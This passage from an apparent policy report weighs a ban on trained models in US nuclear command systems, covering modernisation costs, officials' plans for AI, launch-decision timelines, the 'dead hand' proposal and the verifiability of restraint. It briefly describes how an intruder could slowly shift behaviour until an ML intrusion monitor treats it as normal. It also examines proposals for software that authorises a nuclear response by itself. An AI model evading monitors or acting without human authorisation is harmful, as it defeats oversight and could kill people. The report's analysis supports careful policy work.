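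| Adviser's notes | Office software | On paper, but not through the NC3 purchase | Drafts, chatbot logs, interviews |

The inspector could be fairly confident about the satellite alert, because reviewers could rebuild the detection program from its source code and compare it with the installed copy, as the Air Force does for software that handles launch signals. They would repeat the comparison after every update. For the tracking filter, they would depend on the developer's notes, which might not have survived.

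The background page is even harder to check, because nothing in the finished text reliably shows which tool wrote it. The inspector would need the chatbot's logs. The Department's September instruction requires audit access to the AI tools its developers use to write software, but not to the tools its analysts use to write reports.

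## What would nuclear modernisation lose under a restriction?

A restriction that kept every trained model out of nuclear command would still rule out some planned uses. The United States is replacing much of its NC3, and the officials responsible want machine learning to do several jobs in the new system. How much would be lost depends on how far those plans have progressed and whether ordinary software could do the same work.

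### What the United States is replacing

Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, describes the main replacements in *On the Precipice* (2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020) give earlier details in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

| Existing equipment | Replacement | Public plan |
|---|---|---|
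| SBIRS warning satellites | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) | 2020 plan: first launch by 2025, full constellation by 2029 |
| Ground system for warning satellites | Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) | In development, with a new award in May 2025 |
| AEHF communications satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) | Replacement by the 2030s; $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites in July 2025 |
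| E-4B command aircraft | Survivable Airborne Operations Center | $13 billion contract in April 2024 |
| Early-warning radars | The same radars, upgraded in stages | Under way |

The dates for Next-Gen OPIR may no longer be current. In January 2026, Hays still expected SBIRS to give the first sign of a missile attack.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected in April 2025 that NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034 (Breaking Defense, 2025). This is probably still its latest projection. Modernisation accounts for $79 billion of the total (CBO, 2025), and the rest presumably pays for running and maintaining the equipment. Neither figure includes NC3's share of a further $129 billion that CBO allows for cost growth across all nuclear forces.

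These projections have risen steeply. CBO expected NC3 to cost $58 billion from 2017 to 2026, and a later report raised the ten-year figure from $77 billion to $94 billion, according to Arms Control Today's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises*. CBO (2023) estimated that modernising NC3 and the nuclear weapons laboratories together would cost $108 billion over ten years. By 2025 the equivalent figure was $151 billion. Not all of the increase is due to cost overruns, because each projection covers a different decade and prices rose in between.

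Keeping the old equipment is not a realistic alternative. The E-4B is an early-model Boeing 747 that is becoming harder to maintain. The network that carries emergency action messages to the forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used floppy disks until 2019. The threats have changed too. The United States relies on a few large warning satellites, which a former commander of STRATCOM called "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017, and it has closed the radars that faced south. New submarines, bombers and missiles must also be able to connect to NC3, so engineers sometimes have to upgrade an old system that will soon be retired.

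Solving these problems does not require machine learning, and the restriction would not stop the Department of Defense from buying new aircraft, satellites or computers. Dumbacher and Stoutland reviewed 46 nuclear modernisation programmes, mostly through budget requests for 2020 and 2021. They found new digital components in 41 but new automation or machine learning in only 11. The 11 include simple devices, such as an automatic switch between main and backup power at missile sites.

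On those figures, at least 35 of the 46 programmes could have gone ahead unchanged. The sample is an imperfect guide to NC3, though, because it included bombs, aircraft and submarines and left out many command systems. Officials have also become more interested in AI since 2020.

### Why choices made now will last

Nuclear command equipment tends to stay in service far longer than ordinary computers. The Air Force first fielded the network with the floppy disks in 1963 and has since replaced parts of it, but never the whole. Engineers can send new software to a satellite, but they cannot fit a faster processor after launch. Designers therefore have to decide years in advance whether to include enough computing capacity for a trained model.

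Some of the new systems would allow machine learning to be added later. Hays writes that ESS has a modular design, partly to allow AI later. The head of the Raytheon division that was developing FORGE in 2020 said it works somewhat like a smartphone, because many organisations can write applications for it. If the Space Force left machine learning out of FORGE today, it could add a machine learning application in 2035. This weakens the argument that a state which leaves machine learning out now will have to wait decades to add it.

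Removing a trained model from a programme that relies on it would be harder than adding one later. Suppose the Space Force launched hundreds of small tracking satellites and relied on a trained model to sort their data. If it later had to remove the model, it might have too few analysts to do the sorting and no tested fixed-rule program to use instead. A restriction would be much easier to apply while programmes still had a working alternative.

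That time may already have passed for some equipment. Of the 38 Department of Defense programmes in the 2020 sample that were still in research and development, 19 had reached operational system development, the last of the seven research and development phases.

Hays raises a related problem with certification. SBIRS and AEHF have nuclear certification, but the military is deploying uncertified networks of smaller satellites that may contribute to NC3. The Department is buying these satellites faster than it is answering questions about their use. Hays asks how commanders should weigh the networks' lower-quality data, and how anyone can assure the system if AI helps to combine the data.

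### What officials want AI to do

The table lists five functions for which officials have proposed machine learning. The judgements in the last column are inferences, because the Department has not published comparisons of the two kinds of software for these functions.

| Function | Who proposes it | Public status | Could software without learning do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Department of Defense, for FORGE; Missile Defense Agency | Planned, with some experiments | Mostly, but perhaps not for subtle decoys |
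| Routing messages | Air Force Global Strike Command | Proposed | Yes, if it knows which links are sound |
| Detecting intrusions | Navy; Space Force | Entering NC3 | Partly |
| Predicting maintenance | Space Force | Proposed for NC3; the Navy has tried it on fighter aircraft | Often |
| Planning and tracking forces | STRATCOM | In development | Yes for calculations, poorly for summarising text |

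FORGE's developers planned to use machine learning to process warning data quickly and send it to the right people. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missiles in cluttered surroundings. Hays adds that AI might recognise false signals from space debris or reflected sunlight. A fixed-rule program could do some of this, for example by calculating when the sun, a bank of cloud and a satellite are in line and marking any alert from that direction as doubtful. It would have more trouble with decoys that differ from real warheads in many small ways, so a restriction could worsen performance against them.

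The case for machine learning is weaker in message routing. On 5 March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, director of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a symposium that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for an order. He thought no human operator could do this with signals going in 100 directions, according to *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025).

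An ordinary program could choose the most reliable route through the network using route-finding methods from the 1950s. Suppose one route has two links, each with a 90 per cent chance of being intact. Both will work 81 per cent of the time. A longer route with three links at 95 per cent will work about 86 per cent of the time, so the program picks the longer one. It can compare routes across thousands of links almost instantly. Estimating the percentages is harder when an enemy is jamming or hacking the network, and machine learning might help with that. But the military already sends emergency action messages by several routes at once, which makes choosing the best one less important.

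At the same symposium, Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command, the Space Force's main buying organisation, proposed using historical data to predict maintenance needs and plan upgrades. An earlier Navy project for F/A-18 fighters used sensor data to order parts before they were needed, which cut repair time by 45 per cent and parts ordered per repair by 40 per cent, according to Dumbacher and Stoutland. NC3 might gain less. There are only four E-4Bs, so they produce few failures for a model to learn from, and technicians can replace parts at fixed intervals. The 2019 proposal would allow this use, subject to procurement guidelines.

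Planning would lose more. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled tools to support its leaders' decisions. The next month he said that if the president asked how to carry out an idea, he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted help processing reconnaissance and tracking the status of his forces.

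Much of this work is arithmetic and record-keeping. Ordinary optimisation software can match available weapons to targets, and a database can report which bombers are ready. STRATCOM's planning network was already partly automated in 2020, when Dumbacher and Stoutland described it as "right in the decision-making process". An earlier plan to automatically draft courses of action had not led to a contract by then. Trained models are most likely to outperform ordinary software at reading thousands of intelligence reports or suggesting options that planners had not considered, but mistakes are also hardest to notice in those tasks.

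### What the officials' assurances cover

Officials who want AI in NC3 nearly always add that it will not decide to use nuclear weapons. On 13 August 2024, Cotton told reporters that STRATCOM had nothing like the computer that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames* (The Washington Times, 2024). In his March 2025 statement to the Senate, he repeated the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise of a human in the loop almost word for word. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, said at the March 2025 symposium that the human making the decision would always be the president.

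Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, as director of the office that coordinates NC3 modernisation, told Inside Defense that algorithms would not make decisions or execute the nuclear mission. She wanted to use machine learning to exchange information more efficiently.

There is no reason to doubt the officials' sincerity, but their promises are about the launch decision. The restriction would mainly affect software used before that point, where the officials openly favour AI. Neuman said a person must check the data because AI is only as good as the data it receives, but he also wanted AI for routing because no person could follow all the signals. If operators cannot follow the network well enough to choose a route, they may not be able to tell when the software has chosen a bad one.

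### Machine learning as a defence against intruders

Cyber defence is where a ban seems most likely to take away something the military already uses. In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But they said progress had not stopped, citing AI in NC3 cybersecurity.

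Their assessment suggests that a restriction would currently disrupt few nuclear programmes. It does little to ease Shanahan's worry about AI that influences nuclear decisions through intelligence and planning.

The Navy's budget documents show that by 2020 it planned to bring NC3 into a cyber-defence effort that used machine learning to spot dangerous activity and respond faster, according to Dumbacher and Stoutland. A second Navy programme was looking at using machine learning to find and repair weaknesses in its networks. The results do not seem to be public, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

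Defenders want such tools because conventional intrusion detection looks for signatures, which are recognisable traces of earlier attacks, and can miss a new kind of attack. A trained monitor learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It might flag a maintenance account copying files at 3 a.m. to a computer it had never contacted. Better detection could matter a great deal, given how easily the testers in GAO's 2018 audit escaped notice.

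Engineers can also stop unfamiliar attacks more simply, by listing every program that may run and every connection a machine may make, and blocking everything else. This suits a warning radar, which sends the same kinds of message to the same few computers every day. It works less well on a planning network, where staff do different work each day. It also fails if the attack arrives inside an approved update, or if an insider misuses legitimate access. A trained monitor might catch either by noticing a change in behaviour.

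But the monitor could itself become a target. It needs access to much of the network, so an intruder who took it over could learn a lot. An intruder could also change behaviour gradually until the monitor classified it as normal. NIST describes a similar attack on industrial detectors.

How much harm a faulty intrusion monitor could do depends on its powers. If it only receives a copy of the network's traffic over a one-way link and alerts staff, warnings and launch orders still get through when it fails, although staff may be too ready to believe that no alert means no intruder. A monitor that can disconnect machines by itself can stop an attack in seconds, but an error could cut off the relay carrying an order.

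If a monitor examined a million events a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise ten false alerts a day, which analysts could investigate. If the monitor could act on its own, it would instead break ten legitimate connections a day, perhaps including one that commanders needed in a crisis. Letting the software act is more dangerous, but it also provides much of the speed that attracts officials.

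Avin and Amadae's exclusion covers both arrangements, so it would rule out even the alert-only monitor. Removing that monitor could make NC3 less secure overall, depending on how many extra intrusions it catches compared with how often attackers exploit it. Neither number seems to be public. An alert-only monitor with no control over the network is probably worth keeping, especially alongside strict lists of permitted programs and connections.

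### Hays's case for cautious adoption

Hays opposes both rapid automation and leaving AI out. He argues that NC3 modernisation must integrate AI in ways that make the system more resilient and keep people in control. He notes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points. His report gives an illustrative ranking of uses of AI by risk, and the table below compares some of these uses with the 2019 proposal.

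| Use of AI | Risk, according to Hays | Under Avin and Amadae's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a nuclear strike without human authorisation | High | Excluded |
| Assessing threats with an opaque or unverified model | High | Excluded |
| Sorting information for leaders in command centres | Medium | Excluded |
| Rerouting communications automatically | Medium | Excluded |
| Monitoring the condition of warning sensors and links | Low | Apparently excluded |
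| Predicting maintenance | Low | Allowed, with conditions |
| Simulating an adversary in training | Low | Allowed, with conditions |

The two proposals agree about the most dangerous uses but differ over the middle of the table, where Hays sees manageable risks. He is cautious about these uses because automatic rerouting might accidentally leave a key decision-maker out of a conference, and software that sorts information could bias leaders' view of a crisis. He does not estimate how likely these problems are, so his ranking is more useful for deciding what to examine first than what to permit.

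Hays makes six recommendations for NC3. He puts resilience ahead of speed, because faster software could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a warning. He wants systems whose reasoning commanders can follow and outsiders can audit. He wants designers to include a human role from the beginning, for example through displays that show trade-offs instead of a yes-or-no choice. He also calls for strong defences against poisoned data and deception, and preparation for encounters with rivals' AI. Finally, he recommends using AI to adapt nuclear plans and to work out which forces and communications have survived an attack.

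Some of these conditions would be hard to meet. Hays calls systems that lack transparency or outside scrutiny "unacceptable risks in nuclear operations". Few current neural networks could meet a strict version of that standard, so enforcing it would keep most trained models out of missile warning, much as a ban would.

Hays also suggests building several independent AI systems, with one in daily use and two kept isolated as a check during an alert. If each system were wrong 1 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of the three would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But developers would probably train all three on similar simulated attacks, so the systems could make the same mistakes. Hays sees disagreement between the systems as a useful warning in itself. This is a better argument for the design than the low error rate calculated for majority voting,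 although the systems could also agree and be wrong.

Hays proposes a National NC3 AI Certification Authority that would set standards, oversee independent tests and require a new certificate whenever a model or its surroundings changed materially. He thinks existing oversight is badly unsuited to software that may behave differently between runs or change over time. The authority would fill a gap, since the Air Force's published rules for nuclear software do not appear to cover warning and decision support. Hays does not estimate what the authority or the three parallel systems would cost.

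### Are simpler systems safer and cheaper?

Supporters of a restriction can reply that the Department would lose little, because simple software is safer and costs less to check. The argument is strong for small components, such as the one that authenticates a launch order.

Systems far simpler than today's have also given false warnings. In 1979 a training tape caused NORAD's computers to warn falsely of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Hays links these incidents to the later guidance on confirming a warning with a second kind of sensor, a protection that works whether the software is simple or complicated.

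A fixed-rule program may also stop being simple if it has to match a trained model's performance. Engineers who tried to write rules for every kind of decoy might end up with thousands of special cases whose interactions no reviewer could follow. The Department would then have to choose between a less capable program and one nearly as hard to check as the model.

Very little public evidence supports either side of the cost argument. A trained model needs suitable data, tests against deliberate deception and repeated certification. A fixed-rule version needs engineers to write the rules, and probably more analysts to do what the rules cannot. CBO's totals for NC3 do not separate these expenses, and no public study appears to compare the full cost of assuring both kinds of software for the same nuclear task.

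Experience with nuclear hardware suggests that even small, conventional parts can be expensive to assure. According to Dumbacher and Stoutland, problems with an electrical component delayed the B61-12 bomb by almost two years and added up to $700 million to its cost. They say a part as simple as a $5 capacitor can cause such problems. A restriction that raised the $79 billion cost of modernising NC3 by just 1 per cent would add a similar amount, about $790 million. It could equally save that much by avoiding repeated tests of trained models.

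Because FORGE can run applications from different developers, the Space Force could use it to test what modernisation would lose under a restriction. It could give a fixed-rule detector and a trained one the same recorded sensor data, without connecting either to live warning systems. It could then compare their errors, the hours reviewers spent on each and the cost of certifying every update.

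## Would a state that abstains fall behind its rivals?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that missiles have become too fast for people to handle without smarter software. They also argue that a state whose rivals adopt machine learning must adopt it too or lose ground. These claims are easy to confuse, but they rest on different evidence. Missile flight times bear on the first claim but not the second, because they don't depend on whether rivals use AI.

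### The minutes between launch and impact

A missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), by former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, describes what would happen during those 30 minutes. The table gives his timings in minutes after launch. The column for a 15-minute flight is an extrapolation that assumes every step except the president's decision takes as long as it does in a 30-minute flight. The last column is also an inference.

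| Step | 30-minute flight | 15-minute flight | Could machine learning shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 0–1 | 0–1 | Barely |
| Warning teams judge whether the threat is real | 1–4 | 1–4 | Yes |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4–9 | Not much |
| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 | A little |
| The president decides | 10–17 | No time left | This time is for human judgement |
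| Staff check the president's identity and send the order | 17–20 | 10–13 | Not much, as fixed-rule software already composes it |
| Crews check the order and prepare to launch | 20–22 | 13–15 | No |
| Enemy warheads begin to arrive | 27–30 | 15 | No |

The president has seven minutes in the longer flight and none in the shorter one, because the steps before the decision take ten minutes and those after it take five. For the longer flight, the Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than 10 minutes, while Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows two or three at best. Blair's timings could also produce a figure that low, because ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, and a president who has to wait until minute 15 for confirmation has two minutes left.

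Suppose a trained model cut the warning teams' work from three minutes to one, and a better display cut the briefing by half a minute. The president would gain two and a half minutes, which is a lot for someone who would otherwise have no time to decide. But the radars would not detect the missile any earlier, so in the longer flight the extra time would come before they provided a second kind of evidence. The president might still have only two minutes after that evidence arrived.

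The longest delay before the decision is the five minutes spent getting people on the line. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, in exercises and in real situations. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, suggested training these advisers and making sure the conference stays connected in every scenario, neither of which needs machine learning.

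Newer weapons could leave even less time. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. On Blair's timings, detection takes one minute and the steps after a decision take five, so the president would have no time to decide even if assessment were instant. Blair also expects that Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, in which case faster analysis would not help.

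### Does the president have to decide that quickly?

The deadline matters only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. Submarines at sea can fire later, and in Blair's timeline they begin at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

Chambers and colleagues call submarines on patrol "highly survivable" and report that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launching while incoming missiles are still in flight. They think pressure to launch that quickly would be high only if a massive attack seemed likely to disarm the United States, which they consider extremely unlikely. They think a nuclear crisis is more likely to start with limited nuclear use in a regional war, when the president would have hours or days to decide.

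The argument about speed is more than 50 years old. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. A Carter administration critique in the same collection accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but added that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) would let a president order a delayed response, similar to the idea that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's study group debated. That option could add far more time for a decision than any software.

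Chambers and colleagues would still keep the option of a fast launch, because Russia could then never be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos. But the United States has had this option for decades without machine learning.

Submarines do not solve the whole problem, because someone must be alive and able to send them an order. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. A president who expected to die or lose contact with the forces might feel pressure to order a strike immediately.

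### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, think the existing command system may be too slow for such an attack. In 2019 they considered three ways to cope. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles near its rivals to put them under the same time pressure and give them a reason to negotiate.

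Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three remedies, and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response the president had approved in advance, and order it. They admitted that AI has often failed and that nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars. They said their main concern was the shrinking time to decide, whichever remedy the country chose.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* explained the system further five years later. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice made for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary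 about the switch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment before the system passed it on, and a person would step in if their results differed.

Part of this proposal is sensible. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president could face the decision without having practised it. However, a president could rehearse the decision and record preferences on paper without a trained model.

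The automatic mode is much harder to defend. Lowther and McGiffin say that it avoids giving AI decision-making authority, but the software would decide whether an attack was real and which scenario it resembled, and those are the judgements most likely to be wrong. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some of their errors, but it would not help if they all used the same false sensor data. An adversary has most reason to jam or deceive the sensors during a crisis.

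Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that Russia's new weapons make less difference than Lowther and McGiffin suppose. Over a long distance, a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders get more warning, although they cannot tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles threaten Washington, but they also did during the Cold War.

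That last point is weaker, because an old danger can still justify a remedy. O'Brien's own remedies are mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters aboard submarines telling their captains what to do if the government is gone. These seem better suited to dealing with a surprise cruise missile than an automatic launch system would be. If the sensors missed the missile, the system could respond only after the missile had exploded, and a surviving submarine could do the same.

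O'Brien does want AI in intelligence analysis. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that found such links sooner could give leaders days or weeks of extra warning, far more than it could save during a missile's flight. Avin and Amadae would forbid the use of trained models for this work in nuclear intelligence. A searchable list of ships might have been enough to link the Aleksandrovsk photographs, but with today's volume of data, a state that abstains could lose useful warning.

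### What is known about Russia and China

Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, is the best-known foreign example of nuclear automation, but there is no public evidence that it uses machine learning. Accounts differ about how automatic it is. Lowther and McGiffin write that, once activated, it monitors its link with the leadership and, if the link fails, launches rockets that broadcast launch codes to the surviving forces. Another article in War on the Rocks describes Perimeter as passing launch authority to a lower-level official who operates it, so a person would still make the final choice.

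Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. The improvement could be a trained model or, just as easily, a better radio. Perimeter may have given Soviet leaders more time to decide, because if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

The evidence on China is thinner. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, and the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe preparations to launch on warning. A state that plans to launch on warning has a motive to buy faster software, but that is not evidence that it has bought any. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, reports that a Chinese glide vehicle, the DF-ZF, has autonomous functions, but these concern the weapon's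 flight rather than its command.

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) forecast in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* that the United States, Russia and China would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions.

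Shanahan's statement was probably too strong as applied to the United States, where senior officers had already proposed using AI to route orders and prepare options. In March 2026 the commander of STRATCOM said AI and machine learning were "integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was describing the analysis of large data streams, which need not be part of NC3. Still, there is more public evidence of adoption by the United States than by Russia or China. Saltini warned in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that fear of lagging behind could push the nuclear-weapon states into a race, and statements like those from American officers could add to that fear.

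### How a rival's AI could harm an abstaining state

Suppose country A keeps machine learning out of its nuclear command system while country B uses it for missile warning. If B's software works well, B is less likely to mistake reflected sunlight for an attack, which makes A safer. If it works badly, B might fire at A by mistake, but A could not prevent that by installing similar software.

B could do more damage with AI outside its command system. Shanahan is particularly worried about AI that can find and follow submarines and mobile missile launchers. If B could do this reliably, A could no longer count on striking back after an attack. A trained model in A's NC3 would not hide A's submarines, so A would do better to buy quieter ones or more of them. But A might also feel that it had to launch sooner, and would then value any minutes that software could save.

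Automation could also help B make threats. The War on the Rocks article on Perimeter raises the possibility that a state could use an automated system offensively. For instance, B might seize territory and announce that its computers would launch nuclear weapons in response to any counterattack. If A also had an automated system, its counter-threats might be more believable, but an error on either side could then start a war.

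A's abstention is most likely to put it at a disadvantage in planning. Chambers and colleagues describe an adversary that uses nuclear weapons in a regional war and hopes that the United States and its allies will respond too slowly. General Cotton wanted AI to help prepare options in minutes instead of hours. If B could do this and A could not, B might use the time to strengthen its position. However, the adversary in this scenario expects political hesitation as well as slow staff work, and faster software would not make allies agree.

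Adoption by both sides carries its own danger. Johnson describes a fictional war over Taiwan in which the American and Chinese governments rush decision-support systems into service, partly because each wants an advantage over the other. The systems interpret each side's moves as signs of an attack. A patrol boat hits a Chinese drone vessel at 06:30, and by 07:55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear strike. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and human leaders authorise the attacks. The scenario shows only that such a sequence is conceivable.

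### When does abstaining pay?

A small model can separate the harms that A could avoid by adopting machine learning from those it could not. Each state either abstains or adopts, and four quantities determine how well A does:

- *v* is the net harm that adopting does to A's own safety, after subtracting the benefits.
- *g* is what A gains by being the only one to adopt.
- *k* is what A loses by being the only one to abstain, and could avoid losing by adopting.
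- *s* is the harm that B's adoption does to A whatever A chooses.

The table shows A's result compared with a world in which both abstain.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0 | −*s* − *k* |
| A adopts | *g* − *v* | −*s* − *v* |

If B abstains, A does better by abstaining when *v* is greater than *g*. If B adopts, A does better by abstaining when *v* is greater than *k*. The harm *s* does not affect A's choice, because A suffers it either way. The danger that B will launch by mistake is part of *s*, so it gives A no reason to adopt, no matter how serious it is.

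When *v* is greater than both *g* and *k*, abstaining is better for A whether or not B abstains. Avin and Amadae's case for abstaining unilaterally requires this. When *v* is greater than *g* but less than *k*, abstaining is better for A only if B also abstains. With *v* = 2, *g* = 1 and *k* = 3, for example, adopting would leave A one point worse off if B abstained but one point better off if B adopted. When *v* is less than both, A will adopt whether or not B does. If B reasons the same way, both may end up worse off than if both had abstained, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

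Nobody has measured these quantities, and they surely differ between uses. For missile warning, *k* is probably small if a state has submarines that can survive an attack, and the weaknesses of trained models may well make *v* larger. The state would then benefit from abstaining even without an agreement. A state with a few vulnerable land-based missiles has more to lose from a slow response, so its *k* could be much higher. A state that hoped to disarm its rival in a first strike would expect a larger *g*.

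The result may be different for software that looks for intruders on a network and only alerts staff. If such a monitor makes its owner safer overall, *v* is negative, and a state should adopt it even if its rival does not. The monitor does the rival little harm unless the rival planned to break into the network.

### Why restraint is hard to verify

A state that will abstain only if its rival does needs to know what the rival is doing. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in early 2026, inspectors could look at missiles and count warheads. Abstention from machine learning would be harder to verify because a trained model is a file, and a government could show inspectors a fixed-rule program and install a neural network the next day.

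Foreign inspectors would need at least the code and records that domestic ones would. No government is likely to hand these over, because doing so would reveal the weakest parts of its command system to an adversary. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the way each country integrates AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

Governments could instead describe their safeguards to each other and explain how people check a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study for the US State Department, examined confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command and stressed the value of contact between governments and AI developers. Such exchanges might expose a careless lie or correct an exaggerated fear, but they cannot prove that a network contains no trained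 model.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made several commitments on human control, but none excludes machine learning from nuclear command.

| Commitment | Supporters | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | President Biden and President Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
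| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI |

The British, French and American paper has nearly the same broad wording as the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI. He also says that an early draft of a US declaration on responsible military AI contained nearly the same promise, but that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

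The US–China statement is narrower. It would let either country use trained models to assess an attack and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the subject "low-hanging fruit", arguing that few leaders would want to hand this decision to a computer anyway. Perimeter is a partial counterexample. The statement still has some value as a rare Chinese commitment on nuclear policy, and negotiators could try to extend it to warning and decision support.

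The General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It mainly calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", according to the United Nations. This wording allows for AI in some of these systems. Assembly resolutions on such matters are not legally binding, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state voted against this one or abstained.

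The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it thought could lead to centralised global control of the technology. The Assembly adopted that resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so several nuclear-armed states seem more willing to discuss military AI in general than to accept a UN demand about their nuclear command.

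The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference was another place to raise the issue, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the nuclear resolution's main demands. But these conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can block wording it dislikes. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, so its commitments would not bind them.

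Procurement law could make a national promise more specific, but it works best where a legislature controls military spending and publishes its rules. China's legislature does not independently control the military budget, Russia's has little power over the president's defence plans, and both countries keep much of their military purchasing secret. Their leaders could still order the armed forces not to buy trained models for nuclear command, but other governments could not read the order or find out whether it had changed. The US Congress could pass a public ban that China and Russia could study, though they might suspect exceptions in classified programmes. Neither country has an equally visible way to reciprocate.

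## Could a narrower rule give most of the protection at less cost?

A ban on every trained model in NC4ISR would treat an intrusion monitor that only raises alerts the same as a model that ranks nuclear options for the president. Taken literally, it would also cover word processors that suggest how to finish a phrase. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of security and technology, calls that use of AI entirely uncontroversial in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He and others have looked for rules that separate the dangerous uses from the harmless ones.

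### Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses

Lin proposes five principles. People should keep meaningful control over nuclear decisions, not just the last word. Governments should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture, meaning their weapons, their plans for using them and their command arrangements. Governments should not expect international limits on AI in nuclear systems, because nobody could verify compliance. They can still limit their own uses. Finally, AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

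A false alarm from a trained model is most dangerous in a state that might launch its silo-based missiles on warning, such as the United States. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it could wait for better evidence. A rule strict enough for the United States might therefore be stricter than Britain needs.

Lin suggests that AI could strengthen control by helping to vet people who work with nuclear weapons. The US military continuously checks these people for signs of unreliability, such as money problems, drug misuse or security violations, and software could flag items for a person to review. Avin and Amadae would allow this too.

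The most useful part of Lin's work for a buyer is his advice on self-restraint, which lists six conditions that make a use less risky. The table applies them to the five example components, assuming each contained a trained model. Lin did not assess these components himself, so the answers are inferences.

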